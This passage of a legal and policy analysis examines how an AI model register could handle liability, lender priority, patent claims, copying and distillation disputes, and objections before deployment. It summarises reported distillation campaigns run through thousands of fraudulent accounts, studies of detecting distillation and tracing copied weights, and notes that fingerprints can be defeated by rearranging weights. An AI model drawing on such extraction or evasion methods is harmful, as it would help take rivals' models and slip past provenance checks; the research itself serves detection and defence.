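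Liability insurance cannot replace an assurance fund where a certificate bars injured people from suing. It pays only when the policyholder is legally liable, so it would pay nothing if the law removed that liability. To bar these lawsuits and still provide compensation, legislators would have to require insurance that paid injured people directly, without proof of fault.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, which regulators could make a condition of a developer's licence. Investors put up the money at the start, and a separate legal entity holds it in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a regular return for taking the risk. If a defined catastrophe occurs, the entity pays out the money and the investors lose it.

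A $1 billion bond would provide the full sum on the first day, but the developer would pay much more than the average loss. If investors wanted 3% a year for the risk (an illustrative figure), the developer would pay $30 million a year against an average loss of $1 million, mostly to have $1 billion ready at any moment. The contract would also need to define the catastrophe clearly, because a vague definition would send the parties to court when victims needed the money.

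Governments can provide the top layer themselves. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and Congress agreed in 2002 to share their losses from large attacks. The government can later recover some of that money through a charge on policyholders. A similar backstop for AI would not need money set aside in advance, because a government, unlike a fund of ten developers, can borrow $1 billion.

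It is hard to decide what developers should pay for this protection. Free protection would give them less reason to avoid a disaster, and a flat fee would undercharge the riskiest developers. A fee based on each developer's risk would require a reliable estimate of how likely its model was to cause a catastrophe. If certifiers could make that estimate, their certificates would seldom be wrong.

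## Which priority claims developers could have, and when they would be fought

Two developers have a priority dispute only if both want something that only one of them can have. Safety certificates don't create such disputes, because each developer can hold its own.

Developers could still fight over other things, such as who owns a set of weights or who invented a training method. One might accuse another of copying its model, or of relying on its safety tests without paying. A legislature could also deliberately create a contest by rewarding the first developer to get a certificate. Different bodies of law govern these claims, and a dated entry would help with some much more than with others.

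### Owning a model or lending against it

A developer could sell exclusive rights in the same model twice, just as a landowner could sell the same land twice. Contract and trade secret law would decide most of that dispute today. Copyright might also matter, but courts have not settled whether it protects model weights, because copyright requires a human author and a computer calculates the weights. If it does, the US Copyright Act already ranks the two buyers. The earlier buyer wins if it records its purchase with the Copyright Office within a month of a sale made in the United States, or at any later time before the second buyer records. Otherwise, the second buyer wins if it recorded first, gave value, acted in good faith and did not know about the earlier sale.

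A developer may offer its weights as security for a loan, so that the lender can take them if the developer doesn't repay. The rule for competing lenders is simpler. Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every US state has adopted, generally ranks them by who first filed or perfected. A lender perfects its security interest by completing the steps that make it good against other creditors. For intangible property such as software, that usually means filing a short notice with a state office, naming the borrower, the lender and the property.

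Suppose Oak Bank files a notice against a developer's weights on 1 February but does not lend until 1 April. Elm Bank files and lends on 1 March. Oak ranks first because it filed first, even though Elm lent a month earlier, and regardless of what either bank knew about the other. Elm could have searched the file and refused to lend.

The state office doesn't check whether a loan was made. It can refuse a notice only on formal grounds, such as a missing name or an unpaid fee. If the developer never had any rights in the weights, Oak gains nothing from having first priority.

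International aircraft finance uses a similar rule. Under the 2001 Cape Town Convention and its aircraft protocol, lenders and lessors register their interests in airframes and engines on a single electronic registry, which opened in 2006. A registered interest has priority over any interest registered later and over any unregistered interest, even if the registered holder knew about the unregistered one. The registrar has no duty to ask whether the other party consented to the registration. A search certificate is initial evidence of when an entry was made, but it does not show whether the named creditor already has an interest or only expects to acquire one. The registry must pay for losses caused by its own errors, but not for losses from false information that a user supplied.

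Ranking claims by filing date would suit lenders to AI developers, since they can search the register before they lend. It would be much harsher on a developer whose weights a thief had copied, because the thief could file first. A register that ranks creditors should therefore leave ownership for a court to decide. The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill with the list of developers, counts unauthorised copying of a frontier model's weights as a "critical safety incident". A victim that reported the theft promptly would have a dated record to set against the thief's filing.

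### Inventing a method first

Two people who sought a US patent on the same invention could once end up in an interference, a proceeding in which officials studied notebooks and testimony to find out who had the idea first and how diligently each had worked on it. The America Invents Act replaced that inquiry with a first-inventor-to-file rule for new applications from 16 March 2013, so the earlier filing date now usually wins.

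The applicant must still be an inventor, however. A later applicant that believes an earlier one took its idea can bring a derivation proceeding. It must show that it conceived the invention first and told the earlier applicant about the invention before that applicant filed.

Such cases are rare, but they can be slow. In *Global Health Solutions v. Selner*, rivals applied for patents on a wound ointment four days apart in August 2017. The patent office's board traced both claims to emails from a single day in 2014. It found that Selner, who filed first, also had the idea first, by a few hours. A federal appeals court affirmed the decision in August 2025, eight years after the applications.

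A developer with a new training method can already use the patent system, so an AI register does not need a priority rule for inventions. An entry that described the method would be useful evidence of what the developer knew on the date of the entry. But if the register published the description, the developer would have only a year to apply for a US patent, and in many other countries it might already be too late. A conclusive entry would be fair only if there were an exception for stolen ideas, and applying that exception would require much the same hearing as a derivation proceeding.

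### Accusations of copying

Disputes about who copied whose model have been more public. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B instead of training it from scratch. Huawei's research lab denied this the next day. It said the model was not made by further training another manufacturer's model, and that its team had followed the licences on any open-source code, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*. Reuters could not find out who was behind HonestAGI.

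*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) describes the group's main evidence, a statistical fingerprint. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer contains several attention matrices, grids of weights that help determine which parts of the text affect one another. The group measured the spread of the weights in each matrix, plotted it layer by layer, and compared the curves of different models. The curves for Pangu and Qwen had a correlation of 0.927, where 1 would mean the same shape. zhangxinyue (2025) reports that the group also found a notice in Huawei's code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

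Even if HonestAGI was right that Huawei derived Pangu from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, Alibaba might have had little to sue over. It had released Qwen2.5-14B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify a model and sell the result if they keep the required notices. A court might have had to decide whether Huawei kept the notices, or whether it misled customers about how it trained Pangu. It would not have had to decide which company could use Qwen2.5-14B, because the licence let Huawei use it too.

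Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, has led to more serious accusations. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses, according to *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026). In September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies (Moon, 2026, *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*).

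Anthropic described the February campaigns as breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions. It also accepted that distillation is a legitimate and common technique, which developers use to make cheaper versions of their own models. Fortune (2026) described the accusation as part of a long-running argument about what separates fraud from normal industry practice.

The law on distillation is uncertain. *Stealing the mind of a machine* (Karim, 2026) asks whether distillation is theft if copyright does not protect a model's outputs. A contract claim avoids that problem but applies only to people who accepted the terms, so it might fail against a developer that bought the outputs from a data broker. Under trade secret law, a distiller could argue that it had reverse-engineered a product on public sale, which is lawful. The model's owner could respond by citing *Compulife Software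 v. Newman* (2020), in which a federal appeals court held that using a bot to take millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be improper, even though anyone was free to look up a single quote.

In such a case, the correlation between the two models' curves is the same whichever came first, so it cannot show who copied whom. A register could help if the older model's developer had deposited a fingerprint on a known date, because the court would at least know that the model existed by then. But the younger model might never appear on the register. The FRONTIER Act counts only the computing used for a model's own training and later modification, and distillation lets a developer gain abilities with less computing. A distilled rival could therefore stay below the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations.

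### Tracing a copy through its weights

Fingerprints of weights are now quite accurate when nobody has tried to defeat them. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that takes a sample of a model and compares it with samples of possible parents. Each sample is between 100 and 300 megabytes, while a typical small model is about 15 gigabytes in full. In the main test, the tool identified the right parent for all 13 models whose origins the publishers had documented. It made no false matches in 107 comparisons between models from different families.

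A court should not read the second result as a false-match rate of zero. If the true rate were 2.8%, the tool would have about a 5% chance of making no false matches in 107 independent comparisons. The sample also consisted of ordinary public models, whose makers had no reason to hide anything.

Unlike a hash, the fingerprint survives compression. A compressed copy of one model scored 0.998 against its parent on a scale where 1 means a perfect match, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. The tool can also analyse some merged models. For one merge of three parents, it estimated each parent's share to within about one percentage point of the published recipe.

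Each compressed fingerprint is only about 1.5 megabytes, so a registrar could store one with every entry without holding anyone's weights. It could then check each new model against all the earlier ones on the day of filing. That check would have been useful in the Huawei dispute. Bin Adil and Aamir report that unrelated models typically have correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 on the measure that gave 0.927 for Pangu and Qwen. People argued over the 0.927 figure for days before anyone compared it with that range. The group's analysis later disappeared from the internet, and no neutral body could repeat it.

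Someone hiding a copy can defeat three of the tool's four measures by rearranging the weights without changing how the model behaves. The tool also gives no verdict when a model has a different number of layers from its parent. It cannot detect distillation, because a distilled model is trained on its teacher's answers and shares none of the teacher's weights.

### Detecting distillation

Tests for distillation look for traces of the teacher model in the student's output or in the probabilities the student assigns to text. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the probability a model assigns to a candidate teacher's answers, compared with an earlier version of the same model. If training raised the probability of one teacher's answers much more than the others', that teacher is the suspected source. The method identified the correct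 teacher from ten candidates for all seven public models they tested.

The method was less reliable at deciding whether any candidate was the teacher. Rawat and colleagues ran 76 tests on models they had distilled themselves, leaving the true teacher out of the candidates in half of them. The method was right in 63 tests (83%) when they had calibrated it on other students of the same teacher. With a teacher not used in calibration, it was right in only 46 (61%), compared with about 38 expected from guessing. It also wrongly named a teacher for 5 of the 19 students when the real one was missing.

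When the researchers used only the teacher's final answers, without its reasoning, the method could not identify the teacher of any of the seven public models. Many commercial models hide their full reasoning from users, so an outside expert would need help from the teacher's owner, who is usually the accuser in a lawsuit.

*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to trace a distilled model to its source using only the text that models produce. The method replaces each word with its part of speech and counts short grammatical patterns. DeepSeek had distilled two small models from its larger model R1, and other groups had trained these further to make twelve public descendants. The method traced all twelve to R1. On the two question sets where the number of prompts was varied, it needed at most 100 prompts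 to do this, and with five it traced about eleven on average.

In a separate test on students with known teachers, the method detected 18 of 19 that had learned mathematics and 15 of 19 that had learned conversation. It produced no false matches when the real teacher was absent. Jang and colleagues nevertheless warn against treating a match as conclusive. The method becomes much less accurate if the candidates include close relatives of the teacher. Further training can also hide the original source, so a failure to find distillation does not show that none took place.

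A court would also want to know how often a test wrongly identifies an independent model as distilled. In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) trained 50 small models on a teacher's reasoning and 50 on ordinary answers, then checked which group a suspect model resembled. The test classified every suspect model correctly, whether distilled or independent. But with only 50 independent models for comparison, the lowest false-positive rate it can establish is 1 in 51, or about 2%. A regulator that screened 50 innocent developers at that rate would expect to accuse one of them. Under Chen and Du's formula, lowering the rate to 0.1% requires 999 independent comparison models, which would be very expensive to train at the size of a frontier model. The test also assumes that the teacher's owner has logs of the questions the suspect model's developer sent to the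 teacher.

Developers can prepare for a dispute by putting a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, in their models' text. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) distilled two watermarked models into student models and found the mark in 79% and 81% of the students' texts, compared with 1.3% to 1.4% of texts from students of unmarked models. A developer could deposit its watermark key with a registrar, so that nobody could later accuse it of inventing the pattern to fit a rival's model.

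Resemblance can also have an innocent cause. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) reports that a classifier attributed two models distilled from OpenAI's GPT to GPT, although they had different base models. It also matched four commercially available models mostly to a single family, about as strongly as it matched the two known students, although nobody had reported that the four were distilled. Their developers may have distilled another model, or they may have trained on public web pages that contained its answers. It would be hard to distinguish these cases with a test of style.

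### Reusing a rival's safety tests

Suppose a company fine-tunes somebody else's certified model and wants a certificate for the new version. Repeating every test would be wasteful. But if the company could use the original developer's test results for free, every developer would have a reason to wait for someone else to pay for testing. At present the company may rely on whatever results the original developer publishes, and must negotiate for the others under contract and trade secret law.

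American pesticide law has a more developed solution. A company that submits safety studies for a new active ingredient generally has exclusive use of them for ten years. After that, a later applicant can rely on the studies, but must offer to pay for any submitted within the past 15 years. If the two companies cannot agree on a price within 90 days, either can demand binding arbitration. Courts can review the award only for fraud, misrepresentation or other misconduct, a limit the Supreme Court upheld in *Thomas v. Union Carbide* (1985).

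The EPA does not delay the later registration while the arbitrators set the price, so the product can be on sale throughout the dispute, which concerns only money. A data owner that refuses to take part in the arbitration loses its right to payment, and an applicant that refuses can lose its registration.

An AI register could copy much of this. The registrar would know which developer submitted each test and when, so an entry could reasonably be conclusive on those points. The periods would have to be far shorter than 10 or 15 years, because a test result may be out of date within months. A certifier would also need to check that the original tests still describe the modified model before any dispute over payment.

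### Rewards for filing first

None of the AI laws and bills described so far gives the first certified developer a period without competition. Legislators might be tempted to offer one, because the first applicant bears the cost of an untried process and later applicants learn from the first one's mistakes.

The United States rewards generic drug makers in this way. Under the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, the first company to apply to sell a generic drug and challenge the brand-name drug's patent can earn exclusivity, which bars the FDA from approving later challengers until 180 days after the first one starts selling. During those 180 days, the first generic has far fewer competitors and can charge more.

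Arriving first was worth so much money that companies sent people to wait outside the FDA's offices. In guidance issued in 2003, the agency described applicants camping there for anywhere from one day to more than three weeks. Their order in the queue reflected only their willingness to wait. The FDA decided that everyone who filed on the first possible day would share the exclusivity, and Congress wrote that rule into the statute later that year.

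The reward also let the first filer charge for delaying its launch, since the 180 days did not begin until it launched and later challengers had to wait. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the government alleged that the maker of the testosterone gel AndroGel had agreed to pay Actavis, the first filer, an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year while Actavis kept its generic off the market. The Supreme Court held that such deals can break competition law. By then, Congress had added rules under which a first filer can forfeit its exclusivity, for instance by failing to launch in time.

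A similar prize for AI would encourage developers to file before they had finished testing. The drug statute counts only applications that are substantially complete, and an AI law would need an equivalent test. The law should also let everyone who files within the same week or month share the prize. A conclusive entry could then settle who qualified with little unfairness, because the registrar knows when each application arrived.

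| Claim | Law that decides it now | What a dated filing would show | Could a conclusive entry settle it fairly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership of weights | Contract, trade secret and perhaps copyright law | The filer claimed the model by that date | No, because a thief could file first |
| A lender's rank | Mainly Article 9 | The lender's place in the queue | Yes for rank, no for whether the borrower owns the weights |
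| Copying or distillation | Licences, contract and trade secret law | The model existed by that date | No, because the evidence may emerge later |
| Invention of a method | Patent law | What the developer knew by that date | Only with an exception for stolen ideas |
| Payment for test results | Contract and trade secret law | Who submitted which test, and when | Yes for the submission, no for the price |
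| A reward for the first certificate | None yet | Who applied first | Yes, if near-simultaneous applicants share it |

### Objections before registration

A legislature that wants to hear rival claims before deployment can let people object to an entry before it takes effect. The US Patent and Trademark Office does this with trade marks. It publishes each mark it is ready to register, and anyone who believes the registration would harm them has 30 days to oppose it or ask for more time. An administrative board hears any opposition. Registration is initial evidence that the owner has the exclusive right to use the mark. After five years of continuous use, the owner can make that right much harder to challenge.

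The delay in registering a trademark usually does little damage, because a business can sell goods under the unregistered mark while the board considers the case. But a developer that needs an entry in the register before it can deploy a model would have to keep that model off the market until the dispute ended. A rival could then profit by objecting even if it expected to lose.

Generic drug makers have faced this problem. If a generic maker challenges a patent and the brand-name company sues within 45 days, the FDA generally has to wait up to 30 months before approving the generic. Some brand-name companies added patents to the official list after the first lawsuit and sued again to get another 30 months. In 2003, Congress generally limited them to one delay.

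An AI register could discourage abuse by requiring objectors to produce some evidence at the start and to post a bond that would compensate the applicant if the objection failed. But an objector may have little evidence before a rival's model is on sale. It can search its own logs for suspicious accounts but has no outputs from the new model to test. The registrar could solve this by running the objector's prompts on the model and passing on the outputs. Going by the results of Jang and colleagues, about 100 prompts might be enough for a first indication.

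### Two filings, two days apart

Suppose a register opens in January, and a developer must have an entry before it deploys a new model. Developer A files on 10 January and plans to deploy in February. Developer B has sold access to its own model since October but does not file until 12 January. B alleges that A distilled its model from B's, in breach of B's terms. A hospital has arranged to use A's model from 1 February.

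The table assumes that the objection period lasts 30 days and that a panel must rule within the next 60 days. It also assumes that a conclusive entry gives A its model free of rival claims, with a Torrens-style exception for A's own fraud. An entry that was conclusive only about safety would not affect B's allegation.

| Design | When somebody hears B's allegation | Who decides | What the hospital can do meanwhile |
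|---|---|---|---|
| Bare record | After B sues, probably once A's model is in use | A court | Use the model, unless the court orders A to stop |
| First-to-file rule | The same; the filing date settles only who ranks first | A court, or a special board if the law allows derivation claims | The same |
| Objection period | Between B's objection and 10 April | The registrar's panel, perhaps with an appeal | Wait, unless A gets provisional permission |
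| Conclusive entry | After registration, and only if B alleges fraud by A | A court | Use the model |

Under the bare record, A's two-day lead is almost worthless as evidence, because B can prove from its sales that its model existed in October. B can test A's model once it goes on sale in February and ask the court for a preliminary injunction. The judge would consider B's likelihood of winning, the harm to each side, and the public interest, including the interests of the hospital's patients. If the judge grants the injunction in May, the hospital may have to replace a system its staff have used for three months.

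A first-to-file rule matters only if filing first brings some benefit. If the law gave the first filer six months without competitors, A would get them, perhaps by copying B. An exception for derivation would let B contest that, and the parties would again be arguing about distillation.

The objection period closes on 9 February, and the panel must rule by 10 April. The hospital could lose almost ten weeks, even if B's allegation is false. But it would learn of the dispute before it came to depend on the model. Provisional permission would avoid the delay but leave the hospital in the same position as under a bare record.

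The outcome under the conclusive entry depends on what A knew. If A used fraudulent accounts to query B's model, B can rely on the fraud exception, and a court has to decide the distillation claim when A's model is already in use. If A honestly bought its training data from a broker who had collected B's outputs, A keeps its position, as did the lenders in *Frazer v Walker*, who did not know about the forged signature. B could then lose its claim against A without having had a chance to object, and would have to pursue the broker or claim on an assurance fund, if there was one.

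Any of these designs could include arbitration of the kind used for pesticides. The hospital would go on using A's model while arbitrators decided what A owed B. That would work well if B mainly wanted payment, but not if B wanted to keep certain customers from getting its model's abilities at all. Anthropic also argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. If A's model lacks them, paying B would not make it safer for the hospital to use.
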